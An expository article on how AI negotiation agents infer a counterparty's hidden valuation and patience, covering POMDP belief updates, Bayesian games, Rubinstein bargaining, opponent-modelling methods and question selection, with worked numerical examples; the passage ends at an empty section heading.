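# Hidden information and AI agents: what an agent can and cannot infer about the other party

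## What is hidden from an agent, and how the problem is stated

In bargaining under hidden information, two parties try to reach a deal when each knows things about itself that the other cannot see. Economists have studied this problem since the 1960s, mostly with mathematical models of a buyer and a seller. Artificial intelligence researchers encountered a related problem with robots that had to act without a full view of their surroundings. Both lines of work are now relevant to software agents built on large language models, which bargain, sell and assist through conversation, usually with people or programs whose aims and limits they cannot observe.

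In the simplest case, a seller agent has one item to sell to one buyer. The agent names a price in each round, and names another if the buyer refuses, until the buyer accepts. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Cramton, 1984) analysed bargaining of this form, in which delay is costly.

How much the agent can earn depends largely on two facts about the buyer that the agent does not observe. The first is the buyer's *valuation*, which is how much money the item is worth to the buyer. The second is the buyer's *patience*, which economists express as a discount factor, δ. This is the share of its value that a gain keeps when it arrives one round later. A buyer with a δ of 0.9 values a gain of 10 next round at 9 today, while a buyer with a δ of 0.5 values it at 5.

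The buyer is the agent's *counterparty*, the other party in an interaction, whether human or machine. Valuation and patience are *hidden variables*, quantities that affect the outcome but that the agent never observes directly. A party's *type* is the full set of its private characteristics, and how much it includes depends on the model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, built a price-negotiation test for language models in which the simulated counterparty has a private price limit, a degree of urgency and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Urgency in that test changes how the counterparty behaves but not what a deal is worth to it, unlike the discount factor, which enters the payoff.

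A *reservation price* is the highest price a buyer will pay or the lowest a seller will accept. For a buyer who can't get the item elsewhere, it equals the valuation. A buyer who values the item at 100 but can get the same thing in another shop for 80 has a reservation price of 80. When the buyer's reservation price is above the seller's, any price between the two leaves both better off, and this interval is called the "zone of possible agreement". Both ends are private, so, as Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, neither side knows whether the zone exists. *Surplus* is the buyer's valuation minus the seller's cost, the total gain that the price divides between them. If an item costs 20 to supply and is worth 100 to the buyer, the surplus is 80, and a price of 70 gives 50 of it to the seller and 30 to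 the buyer.

The agent does have the *history*, which is everything both sides have observably done and said so far. From the history it can form a *belief*, a probability distribution over the buyer's possible types. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play*, use "belief" in this technical sense, for a distribution over the hidden variables of a game, and note that it need not match what philosophers of mind mean by the word. To get from behaviour to a belief, the agent also needs a *response model*, an assumption about how each type would act in each situation. A refusal at 70 is evidence about the buyer's valuation only if the agent has some view of which buyers refuse 70.

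### Incomplete, imperfect and partial information

Three terms for not knowing something sound alike, and writers often use them loosely.

*Incomplete information* means that a player does not fully know the rules of the game, especially what the outcomes are worth to the other side. The economist John Harsanyi gave the idea its modern form in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967). He listed three things players may not know: what physical result their choices will produce, how much someone values a result, and which strategies someone has available. He then reduced all three to ignorance about payoffs. For instance, a strategy that a player cannot use can be modeled as one with a payoff so low that the player would never choose it.

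*Imperfect information* means that a player knows the rules but has not seen some event within the game, such as an opponent's move or the deal of the cards. Poker is the usual example, and Kuhn poker is a simplified form of it. Sobotka and colleagues tested language models on an enlarged version of Kuhn poker with three players, 20 numbered cards and up to three rounds of betting. Everyone sees the bets and knows that the highest remaining card wins the pot, but nobody sees another player's card.

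In planning and robotics, *partial observability* means that an agent cannot tell the current state of its world from what it senses. This can happen without a second player, for example when a robot is in a corridor where several spots look the same.

The seller agent has incomplete information because it doesn't know the buyer's payoffs. Research on language models sometimes uses the term more broadly. Sobotka and colleagues apply it to repeated games in which the payoffs are known and only how the opponent plays is unknown, and they acknowledge that this goes beyond Harsanyi's definition.

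### The partially observable Markov decision process

The standard formal statement of partial observability is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, define it by six components:

- S, the possible states of the world
- A, the actions open to the agent
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a moves the world from state s to state s′
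- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s
- Ω, the observations the agent can make
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′

The agent's goal is the largest expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted. Since it cannot see the state, it carries a belief b, which gives each state a probability. After an action a and an observation o, the new belief is

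b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action. The factor O then weights each probability by how likely the observation is in that state, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one.

A corridor of four squares shows how the formula lets a robot learn roughly where it is even when the squares it visits look the same. The goal is square 3, and the other three squares look identical. The robot starts with equal belief in squares 1, 2 and 4. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west; if a wall blocks the move, it stays where it is. It does not see the goal. If it had started in square 2, it would probably have reached the goal, so it probably started elsewhere. Its belief about its current position becomes 10% for square 1, 45% for square 2 and 45% for square 4. After it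 moves east a second time, again without seeing the goal, the figures are 10%, 16% and 74%.

Kaelbling and colleagues stress that an agent should track the whole distribution over possible states rather than only the most probable one. An agent that is very unsure may do better to ask for directions or read a map than to act on its best guess, and it needs the full distribution to know how unsure it is. This distribution, the agent's belief, is also a "sufficient statistic" for the history, which means that once the agent has computed it correctly, further details of past actions and observations would tell it nothing more about the current state.

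The seller's problem fits this framework quite well at first sight. The state is the buyer's type, which stays fixed during the talks, so T is trivial. Actions are prices, observations are acceptance and refusal, and the reward is the money from a sale. O is the probability that a given type accepts a given price, which is the same thing as the response model.

### The Bayesian game

The buyer is also thinking about the seller, so the seller's best price depends on more than what it expects the buyer's payoffs to be. It also depends on what the seller expects the buyer to believe about the seller's payoffs, on what the buyer expects the seller to believe about the buyer's payoffs, and so on without end. Harsanyi thought this regress was the main reason the theory of incomplete information had made so little progress.

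Harsanyi addressed this by adding a lottery. Before play starts, chance draws a type for every player from a joint probability distribution that all of them know, and each player learns only their own type. This turns ignorance about payoffs into ignorance about a chance event that has already happened. Incomplete information becomes imperfect information, which game theory already had tools to handle. Harsanyi gives the example of two competing firms, neither of which knows the other's costs and finances or how much the other knows about its own. Four chance events replace the whole chain of expectations about expectations. Two determine each firm's costs and finances, and two determine what each firm has learned about its rival. A player's type therefore includes the player's information about others as well as the player's own payoffs.

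The device makes the strong assumption that the players share one prior distribution and that each player's beliefs are those the prior implies once he knows his own type. In a later part of the work, Harsanyi took up cases where this assumption fails. There is no obvious reason for a shopper and a language model to start from the same distribution, so the common prior is probably best treated as a convenience in the settings discussed here.

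The result is a *Bayesian game*. When players move in sequence, sensible play is usually defined as a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which consists of a plan of action for every type of every player and a belief for every point at which someone has to move. From each such point onward, the player's plan must be the best available given the belief held there and the other players' plans. The beliefs must follow from the plans by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, wherever the rule applies. Because plans and beliefs depend on each other, they have to be found together.

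The qualification "wherever the formula applies" matters because it excludes events that had probability zero. Suppose that, according to the plans, every type of buyer accepts a price of 5, but the buyer refuses it. Bayes' rule would then require dividing by zero, so the weakest versions of the definition allow the seller to believe anything.

Watson (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, gives an example in which the weak definition of the equilibrium allows an unreasonable inference. A sender chooses a test of a state that is equally likely to be good or bad, without knowing which it is. A receiver sees the test and its result and decides whether to act, gaining 1 from acting in the good state and losing 2 from acting in the bad one. The sender always wants the receiver to act. The sender's best test reports "good" whenever the state is good and half the time when it is bad, so a "good"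 report leaves the receiver two-thirds sure that the state is good and just willing to act. Yet the weak definition also allows an equilibrium in which the sender chooses a fully revealing test, because the receiver would take a switch to the test that is better for the sender as proof that the state is bad. That inference makes no sense, since the sender doesn't know the state when choosing the test. Watson proposes a condition on beliefs that rules it out, and notes that applied papers often don't specify which version of the equilibrium they use.

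### Why a buyer is harder to model than a corridor

A POMDP has to represent the actions of others as noise in T, the rule by which the world changes, as Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) explain in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*. They illustrate the drawbacks with a game in which a player faces two doors, one hiding a prize (payoff 10) and the other a tiger (payoff −100). The player may also listen for growls (payoff −1), which mislead 15% of the time. In a version with a second player who may open doors too, the POMDP treats that player as a fixed 10% chance per turn that each door opens. Two growls from the left are then weaker evidence than before, because someone may have disturbed the set-up between them. And since the noise is fixed in advance, the first player can never learn from experience what the second one tends to do.

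Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's remedy is to include models of the other agent in the state, so that the first agent's belief covers both the physical world and the other agent. A crude model might assume that the other agent picks every action with equal probability. A fuller model, called a type, gives the other agent its own preferences and beliefs and assumes that it acts rationally on them. Those beliefs may be about the first agent, which brings back the regress of beliefs about beliefs that Harsanyi avoided, and in general only approximate solutions can be computed. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi accept this limitation because they see drawbacks in using equilibrium to choose actions. A game may have several equilibria with no clear way to choose among them, and an equilibrium gives little help against an agent who does not play it.

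Unlike the robot's corridor, a buyer not only reacts but also gains if the seller comes to believe that the valuation is low. A buyer willing to pay 70 may refuse that price for this reason alone. The probability that a given type refuses a given price therefore depends on how the buyer expects the seller to interpret the refusal, whereas a POMDP treats that probability as fixed.

### What patience is worth

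Valuation obviously affects price, but the effect of patience is easier to underrate. Rubinstein (1982) quantified it in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, which considers two players who know everything about each other and must divide a pie of size 1. In each round, one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. The player who rejects a proposal makes the next one a round later, and there is no limit on the number of rounds.

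The argument starts from the responder. Someone who expects a share x tomorrow should accept anything above δx today, as Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, puts the logic. Let x be what the first proposer keeps, and let y be what the responder would keep as proposer in the next round. Waiting is worth δ_R·y to the responder, where δ_R is the responder's discount factor, so the proposer concedes exactly that much:

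x = 1 − δ_R·y

One round later the roles are reversed, and the same reasoning with the first proposer's discount factor, δ_P, gives y = 1 − δ_P·x. Putting the second equation into the first and solving for x yields

x = (1 − δ_R) ÷ (1 − δ_P·δ_R)

If two players have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the more patient player keeps 0.5 ÷ 0.55, or about 91% of the pie, when proposing first. When the impatient player proposes first, that player keeps 0.1 ÷ 0.55, or about 18%, and the patient player gets the other 82%. Moving first helps a little, but the patient player gets more than four-fifths either way. The split depends on how well each side could tolerate a delay, even though the responder accepts at once in both cases.

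The exact shares depend on the assumptions. Rubinstein found that if each round costs the players a fixed sum instead of a fraction of the pie, a first proposer with the lower cost takes everything. Rasmusen describes a model in which toughness risks a breakdown in talks, and a variant of it that resembles Rubinstein's produces an even split, with delay. People in laboratory experiments also depart from the formula. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave players unequal discount factors, found that learning and fairness, as well as rationality, shaped the outcome, and that a bias toward refusing inequitable offers helped explain the data. Real markets do show the predicted direction of the effect. Bergemann and colleagues cite a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers got lower prices. The formula therefore seems more reliable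 about who gains from patience than about how much they gain.

### Four possible buyers

The seller agent faces a buyer whose valuation, v, is either 100 or 60 and whose discount factor is either 0.9 or 0.5. The agent initially assigns each of the four possible buyer types a probability of 25%. The seller's cost is zero, so the surplus equals the buyer's valuation.

Suppose the agent asks a price p now, and the buyer expects to be able to buy at a price q in the next round. Buying now gives the buyer v − p. Waiting gives v − q one round later, which is worth δ(v − q) today. The buyer should accept if the first amount is at least as large as the second:

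v − p ≥ δ(v − q)

Moving the terms around gives the acceptance rule:

p ≤ (1 − δ)v + δq

The highest acceptable price is thus a weighted average of the buyer's valuation v and the price q the buyer expects next, with the buyer's patience δ as the weight on q. A buyer with a δ of zero accepts any price up to v, and the highest acceptable price falls toward q as δ approaches 1. This assumes that q is no higher than v. If q is higher, waiting is worth nothing and the buyer accepts any price up to v. The rule also covers only the next round, so a buyer who expects a steep price cut two rounds from now would also have to compare the current offer with waiting for that cut.

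With an expected price of 40, the four types behave as follows.

| Valuation (v) | Discount factor (δ) | (1 − δ)v + δq | Highest price accepted now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 50 + 20 | 70 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 30 + 20 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 10 + 36 | 46 |
| 60 | 0.9 | 6 + 36 | 42 |

At a price of 48, an impatient buyer who values the item at 60 buys it, but a patient buyer who values it at 100 does not. Each of the four buyers would pay more if this were the last chance to buy, so none of these figures is a reservation price in the sense of a final limit.

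Patience works differently here than in Rubinstein's game, because this buyer never makes an offer. If the agent knew the buyer's valuation v, it could ask for v in every round, and the buyer would gain nothing by holding out, whatever the value of δ. Waiting helps the buyer only because the agent is unsure of v and may lower its price after a refusal. The price the buyer expects after a refusal, q, is also hidden from the agent, but the agent influences it with every price it names. If the agent has cut its price by 10 after each refusal, the buyer has good reason to expect another cut.

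## Forming a belief from a history of offers

Besides a response model, an agent that wants to turn a counterparty's move into a belief needs a *prior*, the probability it gave each type before the move. Bayes' rule combines the two. For a type θ and a move m,

P(θ | m) = P(m | θ) × P(θ) ÷ Σ P(m | θ′) × P(θ′)

where P(m | θ) comes from the response model and the sum runs over all the types the agent considers possible. This is the POMDP update for a state that never changes.

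Take the seller and the buyer again, and leave patience out, so that the only unknown is whether the buyer's valuation v is 100 or 60. The agent starts with equal odds. Suppose that the buyer accepts a price p with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(v − p)/s))

The probability that a buyer accepts is 50% when the price equals their valuation, and it rises toward 100% as the price falls. The noise, s, is measured in money. Buyers follow their valuations closely when s is small, but when it is large, mood and error matter more, and buyers quite often pay more than the item is worth to them or turn down a bargain.

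The agent asks for 70 and the buyer refuses. What the agent should now believe depends on s:

| Noise (s) | Chance that a buyer at 100 refuses | Chance that a buyer at 60 refuses | Belief in 100 after one refusal | Belief in 100 after two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 73% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 40 | 32% | 56% | 36% | 25% |

The buyer behaves identically in both rows. The agent's conclusion also depends on its prior. An agent that started 90% sure that the valuation was 100 and assumed a noise of 10 would be 37% sure after one refusal, almost the same as the agent that started at even odds and assumed a noise of 40. A refusal alone therefore does not support any particular conclusion about the valuation.

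Errors in the response model are usually more dangerous than errors in the prior. The prior enters the calculation once, and enough evidence will outweigh it unless it assigned the true type zero probability. The response model enters again with every move. Suppose the true noise is 40 but the agent assumes 10. A buyer who values the item at 100 will refuse a price of 70 twice in a row about one time in ten. After two such refusals, the agent assigns a probability of 0.4% to the true value of 100, where a correct model would have assigned 25%. The calculation does not reveal the mistake, and the agent will probably go on to price the item for a buyer who values it at 60.

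### Methods from automated negotiation

Researchers in automated negotiation, the study of software that bargains, have been looking for workable response models since the late 1990s. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues surveyed this work in *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (2015) and found that the methods, though varied, are used to learn only four things about an opponent: which offers it will accept, when its deadline falls, what it prefers and how it chooses its bids.

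The oldest method in the survey, by Zeng and Sycara, estimates the opponent's reservation price. Before the talks, the agent lists several candidate prices and takes their probabilities from records of earlier negotiations. It then updates these probabilities with each offer, assuming that early offers tend to be far from the opponent's reservation price. Its estimate is the average of the candidates, weighted by probability. This average can mislead when the candidates are far apart. If the agent believes there is a 36% chance that a buyer's reservation price is 100 and a 64% chance that it is 60, its estimate is about 74, which is wrong in either case.

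Many negotiations cover several issues at once. An employer and a job candidate may have to settle salary, start date and days worked from home. Researchers usually assume that a party's utility, its own score for a deal, is a weighted sum over the issues:

u = Σ wᵢ × eᵢ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is what the deal provides on issue i, eᵢ is how much the party likes xᵢ on a scale from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is how much the issue matters to the party. Both sides can gain if each gives way on issues that matter less to it than to the other, so an agent has good reason to learn its opponent's weights even when it does not want to exploit the opponent.

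*Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning* (Hindriks and Tykhonov, 2008) presents a way to learn both the weights and the likings within a single negotiation. The agent starts with a large set of candidate profiles. Each profile ranks the issues by importance and specifies, for each issue, whether the opponent's liking rises with the value, falls with it, or peaks somewhere in between.

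To update these profiles, the agent needs to know how good each bid is for the opponent, which it cannot see. Hindriks and Tykhonov fill the gap with an assumption. The opponent opens with its best possible deal and then concedes at a steady rate, so that its bid in round t is worth u′ = 1 − 0.05t to it. A profile h gains probability if it assigns the bid b a utility close to that figure:

P(b | h) ∝ exp(−(u(b | h) − u′)² ÷ 2σ²)

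In round 4, for example, the agent expects a bid worth 0.8 to the opponent. The actual bid is worth 0.78 under one profile and 0.4 under another. The bid favours the first profile by about 2,900 to 1 if σ is 0.1, but by only 2.4 to 1 if σ is 0.3. The parameter σ has the same role as the noise s in the seller's example, and Hindriks and Tykhonov warn that an agent that overestimates its certainty here may reach incorrect results.

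The number of profiles is also a problem, since n issues and m possible shapes give n! × mⁿ of them. With ten shapes, there are 12 million profiles for five issues and 36 quadrillion for ten issues. Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore propose an approximation that learns each weight and each shape separately, using the current best estimates for all the others.

A method that takes less computation is to count how often each value appears in the opponent's offers. If a job candidate asks for the same salary in nine offers out of ten but names a new start date each time, salary is probably the more important issue. Values that keep appearing are probably the ones the opponent prefers. A related method, by Niemann and Lang, measures the share c of an issue's range that the opponent has conceded and uses 1 − c as evidence of the issue's weight. Counting needs no list of profiles, so it works in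 very large negotiations, and Baarslag and colleagues found it among the most popular techniques in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a tournament for bargaining software. Counting still relies on a response model, in which an opponent gives way first on what it values least. If an opponent repeats a single offer, counting can't show which issue matters most to it.

Other methods estimate the opponent's concession strategy. A common assumption is that a buyer's offers depend only on time:

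offer(t) = first offer + (limit − first offer) × (t/T)^(1/e)

T is the buyer's deadline and e determines the shape of the curve. A buyer with an e well below 1 concedes little until the deadline is near, a tactic called "Boulware". A buyer with a high e, called a "Conceder", makes most of its concessions early. The agent fits the curve to the offers it has seen and takes the buyer's limit and deadline from the fitted curve.

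A formula can fit a buyer's offers very well without revealing the buyer's limit. Offers of 20, 24, 28 and 32 fit a buyer who will reach a limit of 60 in round 10 and a buyer who will reach a limit of 100 in round 20 equally well. Under this formula, the agent cannot tell these buyers apart from their offers until the first deadline, in round 10. Some of the methods that Baarslag and colleagues survey avoid this problem by assuming that the deadline is public, and others use candidate values from outside the current talks. Baarslag and colleagues also describe learning an opponent's strategy as a "moving target" problem, since the opponent may change its behaviour in response to the agent's offers.

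### Tests of how much opponent models help

Hindriks and Tykhonov tested their agent in a four-issue negotiation over a service contract, with utilities between 0 and 1. As the dealer, the agent obtained 0.83 and left the buyer 0.76. A strategy that concedes without modelling the opponent obtained 0.64 and left the buyer 0.56, so the model helped both sides. The agent had a smaller advantage over a stronger strategy, which has no information about the opponent's priorities but uses public knowledge of which deals resemble each other. That strategy obtained 0.78 and left the buyer 0.77. In a ten-issue negotiation with about seven million possible deals, the approximate version of the learning agent bargained about as efficiently as this stronger strategy and reached a somewhat better agreement. Every agent in these tests faced the same software opponent, so the results are limited evidence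 of how the agent would perform against opponents who concede in other ways.

People are harder to predict. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) reviews several agents that negotiated with human volunteers. QOagent used Bayes' rule to infer which of a fixed set of types it was facing. It played in a job negotiation and in talks between England and Zimbabwe over a tobacco treaty. It scored higher than people in the same roles, but the difference was statistically significant only when it played the job candidate or England. Its successor, KBagent, used a database of other people's earlier negotiations to estimate which proposals a person would accept. It did significantly better than people in both roles.

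Kraus also describes a game in which two players may reveal private information before they bargain. An agent that had learned from data how people respond outperformed the human players, who outperformed agents that followed an equilibrium. The equilibrium agents made very selfish offers in the last round, when a perfectly rational player would accept any small gain, but people rejected most of them. This seems to be a fairly clear case of agents losing money because they had the wrong model of how people respond.

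All of these systems predate the current generation of language models, but the approach is still in use. *ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025) describes an agent that entered the 2022 competition. The agent estimates preferences by counting, and it classifies opponents with two statistics computed after each negotiation. For the first, it splits the opponent's sequence of bids in half. If the later half contains more distinct bids, it adds one to the score and repeats the test on that half. A score of 5 means that the later half had more distinct bids five times in a row, down to the last 1/32 of the session, and the agent then labels the opponent Boulware. The second statistic applies the same procedure to how good the bids were for ChargingBoul, and it separates opponents who concede from "Hardliners", who never do. In its next negotiation with a Boulware opponent, ChargingBoul concedes just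 as late.

ChargingBoul came second with an average utility of 0.724, 0.001 behind the winner, and came first in an unofficial rerun after another team repaired its own agent. It is unclear how much the classification contributed. ChargingBoul still ranked first when the agents ran without their learning mechanisms, which suggests that its default strategy of conceding late accounted for much of its success. In a later test against a different set of opponents, it finished tenth.

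### Adding what the counterparty says

These methods use offers alone, whereas people and language models also explain themselves. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, extended the candidate-profile method to cover statements. In their system, a language model reduces each utterance to a target, such as an issue or a comparison between two options, and a stance, such as "prefer" or "oppose". The system then assumes that a party expresses a preference for an issue with a probability equal to that issue's share of the total weight. If one profile gives funding a weight of 0.5 and another gives it 0.1, the remark that funding is important favours the first profile by 5 to 1. For an offer d and a statement z, the update is

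P(h | d, z) ∝ P(d | h) × P(z | h) × P(h)

Konishi and colleagues tested the system in a simulated negotiation over a sports facility, with six parties, five issues and 24 rounds. Agreement was hard to reach, since only 3 of the 720 possible deals satisfied all six parties. They ran each method 500 times, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 playing every party.

| Method, used by all parties | All six agree | At least five agree, including both with a veto |
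|---|---|---|
| Offers and statements | 62% | 89% |
| Offers alone | 56% | 92% |
| Language model estimates the scores directly | 32% | 69% |
| No explicit preference model | 37% | 76% |

Statements raised full agreement by six percentage points but lowered agreement on the looser measure by three. When only the leading party modelled the others, full agreement was nearly the same with statements (46%) as without (45%). Surprisingly, negotiations went worse with direct estimates than with no preference model at all, even though the leading party's estimates of the others' scores were almost as accurate on average as with the combined method (a mean squared error of 163 against 159). Konishi and colleagues suggest that the combined method did better because its errors were spread more evenly across the parties.

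The formula makes two assumptions that may fail outside the simulation. It assumes that statements are broadly truthful, but a counterparty with something to hide has no reason to tell the truth. It also assumes that the offer and the statement are independent once the profile is known. If a party calls funding important and then proposes a deal with generous funding, the statement and the offer may amount to one piece of evidence, but the formula counts them as two. This makes the agent more confident in its belief than it should be, as does a noise setting that is too low.

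A language model can also supply the response model. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) describes a system that gives a language model the rules and history of a negotiation and instructs it to answer as the opponent would. The model first summarises the opponent's pattern of behaviour, then writes a reply in that role. This removes the need to choose a concession curve in advance. However, a single simulated reply shows what the opponent might do but not how sure the agent should be, and its assumptions are harder to inspect than a value of σ.

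### Choosing the most informative question

An agent that can ask questions also has some control over the evidence it receives. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, applied Bayesian experimental design, a statistical theory of which experiment to run next, to language models. Their system chooses the question with the greatest *expected information gain*. The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. For a question x with an answer y,

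EIG(x) = H(y) − average over θ of H(y | θ)

The first term is how uncertain the agent is about the answer. The second is how uncertain it would still be if it knew the hidden variable θ. Subtracting the second term gives a low score to questions whose answers are hard to predict but unrelated to θ.

Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with the game 20 Questions, in which a player must identify a person, animal or thing. The player already knows that the target is a man born in the twentieth century. "Is this person European?" scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits, because the candidates divide almost evenly and the answer is clear for nearly all of them. A question about whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal scores 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01 bits. Its answer is nearly as uncertain in advance, but would remain so even if the player knew who the man was.

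Each turn of BED-LLM has four steps:

1. The language model proposes a varied set of hypotheses, checks each one against all earlier answers and discards those that conflict. The survivors receive equal probability.
2. It proposes a set of candidate questions.
3. For each question and each hypothesis, the system takes the probability of every possible answer from the model and uses these to compute the expected information gain.
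4. The system asks the highest-scoring question and adds the answer to the history.

Across six language models and three sets of 100 targets, BED-LLM's success rate in identifying the target was on average 37.4 percentage points higher than that of direct prompting. With GPT-4o and a set of celebrities, direct prompting succeeded 45% of the time and BED-LLM 86%. Choosing the question that divides the hypotheses most evenly, which leaves out the second term of the formula, reached 63%.

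Choudhury and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. With GPT-4o and a set of animals, the full system succeeded 93% of the time. Success fell to 70% when the model itself picked the best question from the same candidates. It fell to 25% when the system skipped checking hypotheses against earlier answers, which was worse than the 45% for direct prompting. Choosing questions carefully evidently helps little if the belief behind the choice contradicts the history. All six models date from 2024, so the gain may differ for current ones.

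BED-LLM had a smaller advantage over direct prompting in a second experiment, where the hidden variable, a simulated user's taste in films, was vaguer than in 20 Questions. The system asked the user five multiple-choice questions and then recommended ten films. BED-LLM's recommendations still received better ratings than those from direct prompting, most clearly when the questioner and the simulated user ran on different families of model.

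The same formula applies to prices, since an offer is in effect a question with two answers. If the buyer's value is equally likely to be 100 or 60 and the noise is 10, a price of 80 yields about 0.47 bits. A price of 40 yields only about 0.05 bits, because the buyer will probably accept it at either value. Prices also affect revenue. A price of 70 yields slightly less information than 80 (0.41 bits) but brings in more on average from a single round, about 43 compared with 40.

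### Beliefs about beliefs

The logistic formula leaves out buyers who think about what the seller will infer from a refusal. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's *interactive POMDP* framework can represent such buyers.

The framework arranges beliefs about beliefs in levels. An agent at level 0 has beliefs only about the physical world and treats the actions of others as noise. An agent at level 1 also has beliefs about the other agent, which it assumes is at level 0, and each further level adds one more step. In the seller's case, the logistic formula describes a level 0 buyer, who compares the price with the valuation without considering the seller. A level 1 seller uses that formula to interpret a refusal. A level 2 buyer knows this and refuses a price of 70 to look like a buyer with a valuation of 60. A level 3 seller allows for such refusals.

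Updating a nested belief takes more work than updating an ordinary one. For every combination of a physical state and a model of the other agent, the first agent has to do the following:

- work out what the other agent would do under that model, which means solving the other agent's own decision problem
- predict how the two agents' actions would change the world
- consider everything the other agent might have observed, and update the other agent's belief for each possibility
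- weight the results by how well they fit its own observation

The amount of computation grows for several reasons, and their effects multiply. If an agent considers M models of the other at each level, planning at level l requires solving on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models and three levels, that is about 1,000 POMDPs, and even one can be too hard to solve exactly. Private observations add more possibilities each round. If the other agent might receive any of six signals per round, a single model of it branches into as many as 7,776 versions after five rounds. This branching does not occur in a plain exchange of prices, because both sides see every move.

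The beliefs themselves also become more complicated. With two possible valuations, the seller's belief is a single probability, such as 36%. The buyer does not know that probability, so the buyer's belief about it is a distribution over values between 0 and 1. The seller's belief about the buyer's belief is a distribution over such distributions, which no program can list in full. Practical systems therefore stop at a low level of nesting and keep only a few models.

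Stopping too early brings back the problem of the wrong response model. Suppose that half of all buyers with a valuation of 100 always refuse a price of 70 as a bluff, while everyone else follows the logistic formula with a noise of 10. One refusal should then lower the seller's belief that the valuation is 100 from 50% to about 42%. A seller that does not allow for bluffing lowers it to 6%.

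## Telling a low valuation from a patient buyer

A buyer who refuses a price may value the item at less than that price, or may value it at more and be waiting for a lower one. An agent that sees only the refusal cannot tell which. A hidden variable is *identifiable* if its different values would produce different observable behaviour. If two values would produce exactly the same behaviour, more observations of the same kind, such as further refusals, do not help the agent tell them apart.

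The four possible buyers, who each have a valuation v of 100 or 60 and a discount factor δ of 0.9 or 0.5, show how this happens. A buyer accepts any price up to (1 − δ)v + δq, where q is the price the buyer expects in the next round. Suppose q is 50, each type has a probability of 25%, and the agent asks for 70.

| Valuation (v) | Discount factor (δ) | Highest price accepted now | Response to 70 |
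|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 75 | accepts |
| 100 | 0.9 | 55 | refuses |
| 60 | 0.5 | 55 | refuses |
| 60 | 0.9 | 51 | refuses |

A refusal rules out only the impatient buyer with a valuation of 100. Three equally likely types remain, and one of them has a valuation of 100, so the agent's belief in that valuation should fall from 1/2 to 1/3. An agent that assumes buyers ignore the future would expect every buyer with a valuation of 100 to accept 70. After a refusal, it would be certain that the valuation is 60, and no later evidence would correct the mistake.

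The patient buyer who values the item at 100 and the impatient buyer who values it at 60 both accept any price up to 55 and refuse any price above it. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two types by the ratio of the probabilities that each would make the observed move. Here that ratio is 1 at every price, so the odds stay at their prior value.

Adding random error to the buyers' choices does not make them easier to tell apart. The gain from buying now rather than waiting is (v − p) − δ(v − q), which equals the highest acceptable price minus p. Both buyers have the same highest acceptable price, so they have the same gain and, under the logistic formula, the same chance of accepting.

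A shortage of data is a different problem. If one buyer refuses a price 32% of the time and another 56% of the time, a single refusal is weak evidence of which buyer the agent faces, but a hundred independent responses would almost certainly show which it is.

The match between the two buyers is also not a coincidence of the numbers. When q is 50, every buyer who satisfies

v = 50 + 5 ÷ (1 − δ)

has a highest acceptable price of 55. A buyer with no patience at all fits with a valuation of 55, and a buyer with a δ of 0.95 fits with a valuation of 150. Even an agent that knew the figure of 55 exactly could conclude only that the valuation is at least 55.

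### Changing what the buyer expects

The two buyers have different price limits if the price they expect next changes. With a q of 40, the patient buyer accepts up to 46 and the impatient buyer up to 50.

The highest acceptable price is linear in q, with slope δ and intercept (1 − δ)v. For the patient buyer, it falls by 9 when q falls by 10, so δ is 0.9. The intercept is 55 − 0.9 × 50 = 10, and dividing by 1 − δ gives a valuation of 100. For the impatient buyer, it falls by 5 for the same drop in q, so δ is 0.5, the intercept is 30 and the valuation is 60.

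This calculation needs variation in q that is *exogenous*, meaning unrelated to the buyer's type. If the agent hints at future discounts only to buyers who seem reluctant, the buyers who expect low prices will also differ from the others in valuation, and the agent may mistake the effect of valuation for the effect of patience.

The agent must also know what the buyer expects. Suppose it announces a next price of 40, but the patient buyer only partly believes this and expects 45. The highest price this buyer accepts then falls only to 50.5. The agent assumes the expected price fell by 10, so it calculates a discount factor of 0.45 and a valuation of about 59, and mistakes the patient buyer for the impatient one.

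In practice, the agent never sees the highest price a buyer would accept, only a yes or a no, and a yes ends the talks. A single buyer will rarely give enough answers to locate two such prices, so the agent needs many similar buyers or one who returns often. All of this assumes that the buyer is not refusing offers in order to pass for another type.

A credible final offer would separate the two buyers more directly. A buyer who is sure no other offer will follow has no reason to wait and accepts any price up to v, so only the patient buyer accepts a final price of 80. An agent that has cut its price after every refusal will probably struggle to make such an offer believable.

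### Price experiments with many buyers

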